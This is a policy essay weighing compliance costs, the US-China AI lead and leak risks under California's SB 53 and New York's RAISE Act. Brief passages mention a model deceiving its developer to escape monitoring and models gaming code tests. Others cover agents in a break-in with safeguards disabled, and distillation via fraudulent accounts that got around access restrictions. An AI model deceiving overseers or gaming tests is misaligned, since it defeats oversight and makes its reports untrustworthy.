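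Rinehart had tried the method earlier that year on a proposed federal rule that would have required quarterly reports from developers of advanced models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year and expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, which works out to about 333 hours each for 15 companies. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) got first-year estimates of 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude, the highest about four times the lowest. He called all such estimates "heroic".

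The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA told the bureau that the official estimate of 5,000 hours significantly understated the work. The chief executive of a company that enables shops to accept cryptocurrency suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Official estimates of paperwork have a poor record in general. Rinehart cites a federal audit that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

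Rinehart's figures don't add up to a large bill, even at a high hourly rate. The highest hourly rate in his article is $395, a market rate for software engineers. At that rate, 2,810 hours cost about $1.1 million. If three states imposed duties with no overlap, the total would be $3.3 million, before any audit fee.

Large developers in New York must also pay a pro rata share of the cost of running DIGIT, the office that administers the law. According to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, the state budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the Act. If the state recovered all of that in equal shares, each company would pay about $2.1 million if there were five, or about $1 million if there were ten. The actual payments depend on how the office divides its costs and how much of the budget it recovers. Some of the $10.4 million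 is presumably for setting up systems, so later years may be cheaper.

A total of $10 million a year per company would therefore be a pessimistic assumption, but it helps show how the burden varies with size. It is 2% of revenue for a company just at the $500 million threshold and 0.025% for one with revenue of $40 billion. The smaller company has a fair complaint, since the work of writing a framework doesn't shrink in proportion to sales, but that complaint is mostly about competition with larger American companies. The US lead depends on the company with the best American models, which is unlikely to be near the bottom of the revenue range. If a company with $500 million in revenue did build the best model, the 2% would matter much more.

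### Lawyers, staff attention and cautious promises

Managing legal risk may cost developers more than preparing the documents, because once a framework is legally binding, every sentence in it can become evidence in a lawsuit. A task list for company lawyers on Mondaq, a legal news site, recommends that the general counsel review the framework and all transparency and incident reports. It also recommends that companies put one executive in charge of compliance and decide for themselves what undefined terms mean, including "discover", the event that starts California's reporting deadline.

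Legal review is the most plausible way for these laws to delay a release. A developer must publish its transparency report by the time it deploys the model. If engineers finish testing on a Monday and lawyers need until Friday to check what the report says about the tests, the release waits four days. The developer can avoid most of this delay by drafting the report during testing, but late results may still require changes.

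Reporting incidents takes more of a company's attention. Agarwal told the Cybersecurity Law Report that the 72-hour deadline may be hard to meet because companies are usually still in chaos, trying to work out what happened. The people who understand the incident best are probably also the ones who have to stop it. New York helps by letting developers amend a report when they learn more. The lawyers quoted in the article also expect an active regulator. Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine called the Department of Financial Services "one of the most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators in the country". Answering its inquiries could take developers more time than the original filings.

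Critics of New York's earlier bill made a broader version of this argument. The R Street Institute's coalition letter, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, argued that AI progresses through rapid testing and refinement, which fits badly with rigid requirements before deployment. It warned that developers would spend "excessive time and resources" on checklists that technical progress might make obsolete. This worry was reasonable when the bill required tests and banned some releases, but New York later dropped both provisions. Only the concern about staff remains, because few specialists can test a model for help with bioweapons, and developers would struggle to hire others to make up for the hours those specialists spend on paperwork.

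The duties also give companies an incentive to promise less. A company could write in its framework that it will not release a model with a certain capability until outside testers have confirmed that the safeguards work, or it could write only that it will take outside testing into account. Before SB 53, a company that broke the first promise faced some embarrassment. Now it can face a lawsuit and a penalty of up to $1 million in California, so its lawyers have good reason to prefer the second version, which would give the public a weaker commitment.

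Vaguer promises make the laws much less valuable, but they don't shorten the US lead, because a vaguer promise is easier to keep and less likely to hold up a release. A critic can't claim that the same sentence of a framework both slows a developer down and lets it off lightly.

### What a lead in months measures

Sacks estimates the US lead at six to nine months, and the Asia Society estimates it at two to three months. On these estimates, a one-month delay would use up between a ninth and half of the lead.

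A common way to estimate the lead is to find when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests, then count the months between the two releases. Each step is open to dispute. A Chinese model may match an American one at mathematics but trail well behind it at finding software vulnerabilities, so an average over many abilities is a poor guide to the gap in any one of them. A government agency worried about cyberattacks therefore has reason to measure something different from an economist. Developers can also tune their models for public tests, which makes them look closer to the frontier than they would on private ones.

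Readers can also confuse the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones with China's lag behind the United States, because several prominent Chinese models are open-weight. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, while developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access. Chinese companies can have closed models too, and American companies release open-weight ones. If a Chinese company's open-weight model matched an American model from eight months earlier, and its closed model matched one from five months earlier, the national gap would be five months.

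Release dates also leave out models that companies have built but not released. A company that has to finish a transparency report before releasing a model can keep using it internally, including to help build the next one. The delay would therefore shorten the lead measured by release dates more than it would shorten the lead in research. Customers would still have to wait, which matters to anyone who values the lead because it gives American hospitals or armed forces better tools sooner.

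### Turning delays into months of lead

If compliance adds *d* days between finishing a model and releasing it, but research on the next model continues in the meantime, every release comes *d* days later than it otherwise would have. The US lead shrinks by *d* days once, rather than by another *d* days with each release.

If compliance instead reduces the pace of research by a fraction *s*, the loss grows. After *t* months, American developers have made only as much progress as they would otherwise have made in *t* × (1 − *s*) months. With Chinese developers' pace unchanged:

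lead lost after *t* months ≈ *d* + *s* × *t*

where *d* is converted into months. A slowdown of 1% over 24 months costs 0.24 months, or about a week.

| Effect on American developers | Lead lost after 24 months | Share of a two-month lead | Share of a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each release one day late | 1 day | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Each release two weeks late | 14 days | 23% | 5% |
| Research 1% slower | 7 days | 12% | 3% |
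| Research 5% slower | 37 days | 60% | 13% |

Rinehart's hours suggest how much these laws might slow a developer. If a developer had 1,000 research and engineering staff and its progress were proportional to their number, the top of his first-year range, repeated every year, would occupy 1.35 of them and slow progress by 0.135%. Over two years, that would shorten its lead by about one day, or about three days if all three states required the same amount of work with no overlap. The $10 million bill gives a smaller figure for a company with revenue of $40 billion. If progress were proportional to spending and the company spent all its revenue on research, it would slow by 0.025% and lose a little over four hours over two years. Research is only part of spending, but if it took just a tenth of revenue, the loss would still be under two days.

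These calculations hold only if staff are interchangeable, and the critics' best reply is that they aren't. If the same five people must finish every dangerous-capability test and also approve every document, their lost time delays the whole company by more than their share of the payroll would suggest. If that adds a week to each release but research continues in the meantime, the lead shrinks by one week. If each delay also held up the start of the next model, and the company released four models a year, the delays would add up to 56 days over two years, which is most of a two-month lead. But the laws don't require a developer to halt research while it prepares a transparency report. Development itself depends on only one filing, the short registration form in New York and Illinois.

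Someone willing to give up a month of the US lead for the benefits of these laws should want repeal only if the laws delay each release by more than a month or slow research by more than about 4% for two years. If they would give up only a week, they should object to a 1% slowdown over the same period. The estimates above suggest a loss of one to three days, which would justify repeal only for someone who thinks the laws have almost no benefit. Two weeks of legal review before every release would be a stronger reason for repeal, especially if the Asia Society is right about the size of the lead.

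In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the security incident at Hugging Face. No state disclosure law required the pause. To lose two weeks of lead through slower research over two years, American developers would have to work about 1.9% more slowly, some 14 times the slowdown that Rinehart's highest figure implies for a company of 1,000. The comparison is rough because OpenAI paused only some of its training, and when one company stops, another American company may maintain the national lead. If a law slows all of them at once, no other American company can make up the difference. Still, the pause suggests that a serious security failure can take more time from a developer than a year of filings. If the duties shortened the lead by one day but reduced the chance of a two-week loss by more than about 7 percentage points,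 they would save time on average, but there is no evidence yet that they do.

There is also no evidence that SB 53 has delayed a particular release. Lehane, Thierer and the trade associations wrote before the law took effect, so they could only predict delays. The law had been in force for five months when Sacks warned that every month counts, but he was objecting to a licensing agency. In August 2026, after eight months under the law, OpenAI asked California to add to it. A release could still have been delayed without the public knowing, because companies seldom explain their schedules and a delay of a few days would be easy to miss. A delay of a month or more would be harder to hide, and companies that wanted the law repealed would have a strong reason to publicise it.

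## Do Chinese developers escape comparable duties?

Chinese developers mostly escape the American duties, mainly because of the computing power threshold rather than their nationality. The Chinese models with published training figures were trained with far less computing power than the threshold, and an American model trained with the same amount would escape too. In China, the same companies face checks before release that no American state requires, but these mainly cover forbidden content rather than weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

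### Where the American laws apply

New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state, wherever the developer is based. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has no territorial clause, so a court would have to decide how far its duties extend.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, sells online access to its model Kimi K3 and lets anyone download the weights. If K3 exceeded the compute threshold, selling access to a customer in New York would bring it under that state's law. Offering the weights for download there probably would too, since deployment includes making a model available for copying.

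American companies do use Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported that Airbnb was using Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and that the coding company Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi. In mid-July, Chinese companies supplied six of the ten leading models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among models, including all of the top five. (OpenRouter serves customers around the world, so this isn't a measure of American market share.)

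An American company that runs a downloaded Chinese model doesn't take over the developer's duties. The California and New York laws bind only developers, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 would also have obligated companies that supplied computing power, as CSIS points out. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a model description on a portal for Dell customers, lists a Dell server that can run the model. Even if K3 were a frontier model, neither Dell nor a bank that ran it on that server would have to publish a transparency report. Light fine-tuning probably wouldn't change this, because the statutes define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing on the model.

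New York might be able to use one clause of its law against companies that host Chinese models. The clause allows a penalty of $1,000 a day against "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement (New York State Senate, 2026). But the law never defines a large frontier model, and only large frontier developers have to file, so a host would have a good defence. If DIGIT, the New York office that administers the law, won such a case, running an unregistered Chinese model could cost an American company $365,000 a year.

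### Which Chinese developers cross the thresholds

*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens for Moonshot's earlier model. By the usual rule of thumb, that comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations. Five other Chinese developers have also published active parameter and training token counts for at least one large model.

| Developer | Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Distance below 10^26 |
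|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Hunyuan-Large (2024) | 52 billion | 7 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 46 times |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 30 times |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B (2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 21 times |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 34 times |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.5 (2025) | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 | 23 times |
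| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Flash (2025) | 15 billion | 27 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 41 times |

These estimates leave out later reinforcement learning, which the statutes count. But for any of the six models to cross the threshold, the later stages would have had to use at least about twenty times as much computing as the original training. ByteDance doesn't publish the corresponding figures for its main Doubao models, so outsiders can't tell this way whether it crosses the threshold.

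The models of 2026 are bigger. K3 has 104 billion active parameters and would reach the threshold after about 160 trillion training tokens, ten times as many as K2 used. Training it on 40 trillion tokens would take 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article by genaiassembling, reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro activates only 49 billion parameters per token. At that size, V4 Pro would need about 340 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

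Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell whether K3 reaches the threshold. According to the same article, Moonshot trained nine "teacher" models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into a single model. The statutes don't settle whether reinforcement learning on the teachers counts towards the final model's total. If the original training took 2.5 × 10^25 operations, everything afterwards would have to take three times as much to reach the threshold. K3 is therefore probably below it, though this is less certain than for the models in the table.

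K3 nevertheless competes with models from companies that the laws do cover. In Moonshot's own results, it scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports early results that put K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on the difficult mathematics test FrontierMath. American developers have also released stronger models since. Still, a company can evidently come close to the frontier without crossing a threshold meant to mark it.

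More efficient training will widen this gap in coverage. Moonshot claims that K3's design is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. If so, K3 needed about 40% of the computing that K2's design would have needed for the same result, but a threshold set at a fixed number of operations doesn't adjust for this. California's Department of Technology can recommend a lower threshold in its yearly review. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, which is especially relevant to laboratories whose records American states can't easily inspect. K3 would cross the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations after training on only 16 trillion tokens, about as many as K2 used, and European regulators can also designate models below that threshold.

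The $500 million revenue threshold separates the Chinese technology groups from the start-ups. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi each take in tens of billions of dollars a year or more, so any of them would be a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a frontier model. Moonshot probably wouldn't qualify. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot's financial adviser put its annual recurring revenue above $200 million. Recurring revenue projects current subscription income over a year, while the laws use gross revenue from the previous calendar year, but $200 million is well below the threshold on either measure. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, reported revenue of about $43 million for 2024 and would have needed to grow more than elevenfold to reach the threshold.

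Counting affiliates' revenue complicates this. Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in Moonshot, but an investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the company or the two are under common control. DeepSeek publishes no revenue figure, and its founder also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose revenue would have to be added.

A start-up that crossed only the compute threshold would have only the lighter duties, which carry no civil penalty. The basic transparency report is so short that avoiding it saves a developer almost no work. Moonshot's page for K3 already gives a website, a contact address and the kinds of work the model is meant for. Staying below the compute threshold matters much more for a company of Alibaba's size, which would otherwise have the full set of duties.

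New York's original bill might have applied to some Chinese developers because it covered distilled models, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models. Dropping that provision helped American start-ups that use distillation, but it also removed a possible way to regulate Chinese companies that had trained on American models' outputs.

### Collecting a penalty from abroad

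John Eden, a lawyer at BurgherGray, argued in the firm's *New York's RAISE Act: A Critical Assessment* that New York's wording could cover Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance and Baidu. But he wrote that the attorney general would have no practical way to make a developer with no American presence comply, hand over records or pay a penalty, so the law might burden American developers and leave foreign competitors "effectively untouched". He wrote in January 2026, before the amendments, but the final law has the same broad scope and no special means of enforcement abroad.

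The state would first have to persuade an American court that it had jurisdiction, and sales to customers in New York would help. The state would then have to deliver the court papers through the Chinese authority that handles foreign lawsuits, which can take many months. If the company ignored the case, the state could win by default. Collecting the money would be harder, because courts rarely enforce penalties owed to a foreign government, so the state would need to find assets or income in the United States.

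An unpaid judgment could disrupt Alibaba's and Tencent's business with American customers and investors. A start-up that mainly gives away model weights has less for a court to seize. But start-ups are also the companies most likely to fall below the revenue threshold, in which case they would owe no penalty under the present rules. Eden's objection therefore applies best to a future DeepSeek or Moonshot that has crossed both thresholds and has no assets in America.

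Chris Lehane of OpenAI was probably right that Chinese companies are unlikely to obey state laws. But the laws don't yet require much of those companies for most of the models above. Lower thresholds would extend the laws to these models but wouldn't solve the enforcement problem, because the penalty clauses provide for fines and do not let a state take a model off the market.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services give its regulator a stronger power. If a foreign service offered to people in China breaks Chinese rules, the regulator can have technical measures taken against it, which in practice means blocking it.

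### What Chinese law requires at home

The main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online content and data. Most of the rules apply when a company offers a service to the public, regardless of the computing power behind it.

| Chinese instrument | Does it bind companies? | Main risks | Who receives information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing rules (March 2022) | Yes, for services able to influence public opinion | Manipulation of opinion, unfair treatment of users | CAC receives a self-assessment; the public sees a short description |
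| Interim Measures on generative AI (August 2023) | Yes, for services offered to the public in mainland China | Forbidden content, discrimination, privacy, intellectual property | CAC receives the assessment; the public sees a list of registered services |
| Content-labelling measures (September 2025) | Yes | Deception by synthetic text, images, audio and video | Users see a label; files carry hidden data |
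| Cybersecurity incident reporting measures (November 2025) | Yes, for network operators | Attacks, data leaks, failures | The state |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment (January 2026) | Yes, but its AI article sets tasks for the state | Network security; AI risk in general | No new AI report |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | No | A wide range, including weapons and loss of control | No required filing |
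| Rules on human-like services (July 2026) | Yes | Emotional dependence, self-harm, harm to minors | The state receives assessments; users receive warnings |

The Interim Measures come closest to a licence. A developer whose public chatbot could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. In practice, the developer also registers the model with the CAC before launch, and the CAC can send the model back for changes. The CAC had listed 302 registered services by the end of 2024.

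A national standard for the assessment lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators rely on it when they review a registration.

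SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no equivalent to China's registration requirement for public chatbots. David Sacks's warning about an "FDA for AI" describes that requirement better than it describes either state's law. If registration delays a Chinese launch by even a few weeks, the delay is longer than the one to three days by which the American paperwork is estimated to reduce a developer's lead. However, the delay affects Chinese customers more than Chinese research. The Interim Measures exempt research and development that a company hasn't offered to the public in China, so a laboratory can keep using an unregistered model to build the next one.

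Because of that exemption, the Interim Measures also do not cover catastrophic risk from internal use, which SB 53 requires large developers to address. A Chinese laboratory that runs a powerful model only for its own engineers has no such duty under the Measures.

China's incident-reporting rules are broader than California's in some respects and narrower in others. Operators of critical infrastructure in China must report serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour, while most other companies have four hours to tell the provincial office of the CAC. An incident can qualify if it causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or exposes the personal data of more than a million people. The theft of a valuable model's weights could therefore require a report within hours in China, while California requires one only if the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe.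 California might, however, require a report when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. China probably wouldn't require one if no network was damaged, because its rules concern harm to networks and data.

The amended Cybersecurity Law mentions AI directly for the first time. It commits the state to support AI research, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It also raises the maximum fine for the most serious network-security violations to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. But it doesn't require developers to assess catastrophic risks. The Governance Framework discusses those risks in more detail, including help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control over AI. A standards committee under the CAC published it as guidance, so companies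 aren't legally required to follow it.

The rules on human-like services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, are binding, but they cover chatbots that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users. A company could comply fully without learning whether its model helps people make weapons. The December 2025 draft proposed a security assessment for services with more than a million registered users and a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

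Chinese developers thus face a real regulatory burden, which weakens the claim that only American companies are subject to rules. But little of this regulation does the job of SB 53, because developers give the information mostly to the state, and catastrophic risk is addressed mostly through guidance.

### What Chinese developers publish

Some Chinese companies have made voluntary promises. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments on safety frameworks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and Zhipu, signed domestic commitments on safety testing and transparency. But at the end of 2025, when the American evaluation group METR compared the published frontier safety policies of twelve companies, none of the companies was Chinese.

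In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published the most detailed Chinese framework of the year. It sets thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory also tested Chinese and American models against these thresholds and published the results. Chinese researchers can therefore do such work openly, but an institute's framework doesn't commit Alibaba or DeepSeek to anything.

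DeepSeek disclosed more about safety in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek reported that the model on its own was about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer when combined with an external filter. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out. The tests mostly measured harmful answers and resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, so they provide little evidence about whether R1 could give expert help with a weapon.

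Moonshot did some testing relevant to safety on K3 in 2026, but according to scaling01, none of the 35 benchmarks it published at launch was a dedicated test of cyber, biological or chemical risk. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party research notes, lists an evaluation of the model's cyber capabilities, and Moonshot says its in-house coding benchmark includes some cybersecurity and safety tasks. A large developer under SB 53 would also have to say which results it considers dangerous and what it does when a model produces them.

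scaling01 suggests that American laboratories test more thoroughly before release and that this could add a month to their real lead over China. The estimate is a guess. If it is right, though, the difference in testing delays American releases far more than the paperwork does. The state laws don't fix how long testing must last, and leading American companies were testing for these dangers before the laws existed, so repeal would remove little of that delay unless the companies also chose to test less.

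## Could Chinese rivals learn anything useful from the disclosures?

A safety document shortens the US lead if a Chinese developer learns something from it that saves time. People worry about several kinds of leak. A rival might learn methods for building a stronger model, which would shorten the lead directly. It might learn safety techniques, which could be good for Americans too. An attacker might learn where a company's defences are weak, or somebody might steal the confidential reports that companies send to state offices. These last two leaks would matter most if they helped someone copy a leading model's weights, because whoever has the weights can run the model without building it.

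### What a framework and a system card contain

Anthropic's documents are a demanding test of whether rivals could learn anything useful, because the company publishes more about its models than SB 53 requires. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a system card of about 200 pages.

| Content | Help in training a stronger model | Other possible uses |
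|---|---|---|
| Framework: levels at which abilities become dangerous | None | A template for another company's safety policy |
| Framework: safeguards against misuse | Very little | Safety techniques; a rough idea of what a misuser must get past |
| Framework: weight security and incident response | None | Planning an intrusion, if the text is specific |
| Card: training data and process | Very little | None |
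| Card: scores on tests of ability | Some, by showing what is achievable | Comparing products |
| Card: tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks | Little | Copying the tests; learning where the model is most dangerous |
| Card: tests of honesty, sabotage and resistance to manipulation | Some, where a safety failure is also a performance failure | Learning where the model is easiest to manipulate |

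Neither document explains how to build a model. The card describes the training data in broad categories, such as public web pages, third-party data and synthetic data, but doesn't give the number of parameters, the number of training tokens or the amount of computing used. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the parameter and token counts for Kimi K2, so it has told its rivals more on those points than Anthropic has.

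The most useful item for a rival is probably a result from a test of how well the model could speed up low-level code. With an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, Anthropic's model did more than twice as well as in the standard set-up. A competitor could conclude that better scaffolds are worth an engineer's time. OpenAI's release of o1 gave rivals a similar hint. But developers everywhere already knew that scaffolds matter, so the new information was mostly the size of the gain. The test also measured whether the model could do AI research, which isn't one of the dangers that SB 53 lists. Anthropic had published such results before the law existed, and repealing the law wouldn't stop it from doing so.

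Safety and capability overlap. A model that makes its code pass the tests without doing the task is both untrustworthy and bad at programming. If Anthropic published a training method that fixed this, Moonshot could use it to sell a better coding model. A system card mostly reports how often such behaviour occurs, which helps a rival recognise the problem, but the rival still has to work out how to fix it.

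Other safety techniques have little commercial value, and Americans would benefit if Chinese developers copied them. Moonshot, for example, launched K3 without publishing a dedicated test of biological or chemical risk. If it took a test design from an American system card and found that K3 gave dangerous help, it could fix the problem before the next release. Copying the design would save Moonshot some work, but it apparently wasn't doing that work anyway, so the American lead would hardly change.

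SB 53 requires less than Anthropic publishes. It does not require developers to explain how they built their models, and it sets no particular standard for the disclosures, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A company worried about revealing its methods can therefore publish a much shorter system card than Anthropic's.

### What developers may black out

Developers may also redact parts of what they publish to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. The California Legislature allows redactions only where "necessary" for one of these purposes or to comply with another federal or state law. The New York State Senate's text repeats these grounds almost word for word. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*,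 also listed employee and customer privacy. The final text omits privacy, so a company that wanted to redact personal information would have to rely on a privacy law or one of the other grounds.

Neither statute defines a trade secret. In American law generally, the term covers information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An unpublished training method would easily qualify.

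A developer that redacts something must describe "the character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. It must also keep the full text for five years. For example, if a framework describes how a company detects attempts to copy its weights, the company could black out that paragraph and note that it removed details of its detection systems for cybersecurity reasons, so readers would learn that such systems exist.

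The company decides for itself what to redact, and no official has to approve it. If the attorney general thought a redaction unnecessary, the state could sue on the ground that the published document didn't comply with the law. This arrangement favors those worried about leaks, since the company that stands to lose from a disclosure decides first how much to disclose.

### What the states must keep confidential

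Incident reports and internal-use risk summaries go to the state and stay out of public view. The two states protect them differently.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of internal-use reports | "all necessary precautions" | "all reasonable precautions" |
| Staff who may read internal-use reports | Those with "a specific need to know" | Those "authorized to know" |
| What the office may pass on | Incident reports and whistleblowers' reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries |
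| Who may receive it | The Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | "other governmental entities" |
| Risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security | The sender must "strongly consider" them | The office "may consider" them |
| First yearly summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

New York's wording is weaker in every row that concerns secrecy. An official who is authorised to see a report may have no particular need to see it. Because the text doesn't define a governmental entity, DIGIT could apparently send a summary to a city council or another state's regulator without having to weigh the risk first. DIGIT might be as careful as Cal OES in practice, but the statute allows it to be less careful.

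Both states' rules on who may read a report cover only reports "related to internal use of frontier models". If an incident involved only a model already in public use, neither statute would limit which employees could open the report.

California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports from its Public Records Act, which lets anyone ask to see government documents. The Legislature said they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A Chinese company therefore can't get them by filing a records request with Cal OES.

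New York has a similar exemption, but it appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers reports on internal use made "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. California's law puts that duty in the same section as the publication rules, and New York's drafters seem to have moved it without correcting the reference. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature meant it, and New York's general public-records law already has protections for trade secrets. Someone could still argue in court that the exemption doesn't cover the reports, which the legislature could prevent by correcting the section number.

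New York also exempts any report that DIGIT sends to another government body, but only from New York's own public-records law. If DIGIT shares a report with another state, whether that copy is protected would depend on the other state's exemptions, so DIGIT has reason to check them first.

### What Chinese developers can learn elsewhere

Chinese developers have much better sources than safety documents. American researchers publish papers, and some American companies release weights. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, anyone could download the model and study it, including how it uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. No safety framework is nearly that detailed. American developers can learn from Chinese ones too, since DeepSeek and Moonshot have described their own methods at length.

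Distillation requires only a large number of the stronger model's answers, not its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. In the same month OpenAI told a House committee that people at DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

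Anthropic said it traced the accounts through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of that evidence, and Anthropic had an interest in the conclusion because it has argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China. The figures also don't show how much the distillation helped. DeepSeek's share was less than 1% of the total, which is little data for a company that trains on trillions of tokens.

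If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would yield 16 billion tokens. A 200-page system card might contain roughly 150,000, about a hundred thousand times fewer. The two differ even more in kind than in amount, because a developer can train directly on the answers, whereas the card only describes how the model behaved.

Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A rival that can query a new model on its first day doesn't need a transparency report to find out what the model can do. If the figures are right, stopping fraudulent accounts would protect the lead far more than withholding documents would.

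Hiring is harder to measure. A researcher who changes laboratories brings a sense of which experiments failed. Companies seldom publish their failures, and knowing about them can save months of work. The researcher can share this knowledge without copying any files, and no disclosure law makes that easier.

The best-known theft case also did not involve safety documents. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data-centre software while he was involved with two Chinese companies. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, mentions the original charges in a footnote to his House testimony, *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025).

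The footnote supports a general remark about adversaries who pursue AI relentlessly. Frazier mainly argues that the federal government alone should regulate the development of frontier models, partly because laboratories can't afford a separate training run for each state's rules. SB 53 doesn't prescribe how to train a model, so it creates no need for such runs. Frazier also wants states to be free "to specify disclosure obligations in particular contexts", though probably not for frontier development. His testimony helps the case for federal control, but he doesn't argue that safety disclosures leak trade secrets, and the testimony isn't evidence that they do.

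### Weak points and stolen files

Attackers are a more serious worry than readers at rival laboratories. A framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights, and New York requires it to do so "in detail". An intruder who knows which defences to expect can plan around them. If the company promises to introduce a protection by next year, it also reveals that it doesn't have that protection yet.

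Good defences, however, should still work when some facts about them are public. In May 2025, before SB 53 passed, Anthropic announced that it limited how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than 11 days, during which the company could notice. Knowing about the limit would not shorten a thief's wait. Revealing how a company sets up or monitors such a limit is more dangerous, but developers may redact those details, and a competent security team would insist that they do.

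Redaction doesn't protect companies if files are stolen from a state office, which was the trade associations' worry about SB 53. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face suggests how sensitive some of those files could be. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that most of the OpenAI agents involved were copies of an internal research model that the public had never seen. To test what the agents could do, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would normally have blocked dangerous cyber activity.

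A summary of the risks from an unreleased model would tell a reader, possibly months before release, that the model existed and what its developer feared it might do. A rival would still have to work out how to build one, but it would know that this was possible and could assign staff to it early. A foreign intelligence service might care more about which company had trouble controlling its models.

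The files are also more valuable together than separately. A thief who broke into Cal OES or DIGIT, rather than a single company, could compare every large developer and pick the one with the weakest controls. With quarterly filings in three states, five developers would send 60 summaries a year, and any copies passed to other offices would also need protection.

An incident report is most sensitive while the flaw it describes is unfixed. New York's 72-hour deadline is more likely than California's 15-day deadline to make a company report before it has finished repairs. The required description is only "a short and plain statement", so a careful developer can report what happened without explaining how to repeat it, though DIGIT may later use its rulemaking power to ask for more. Few events meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so the internal-use summaries will probably make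 up most of the archive.

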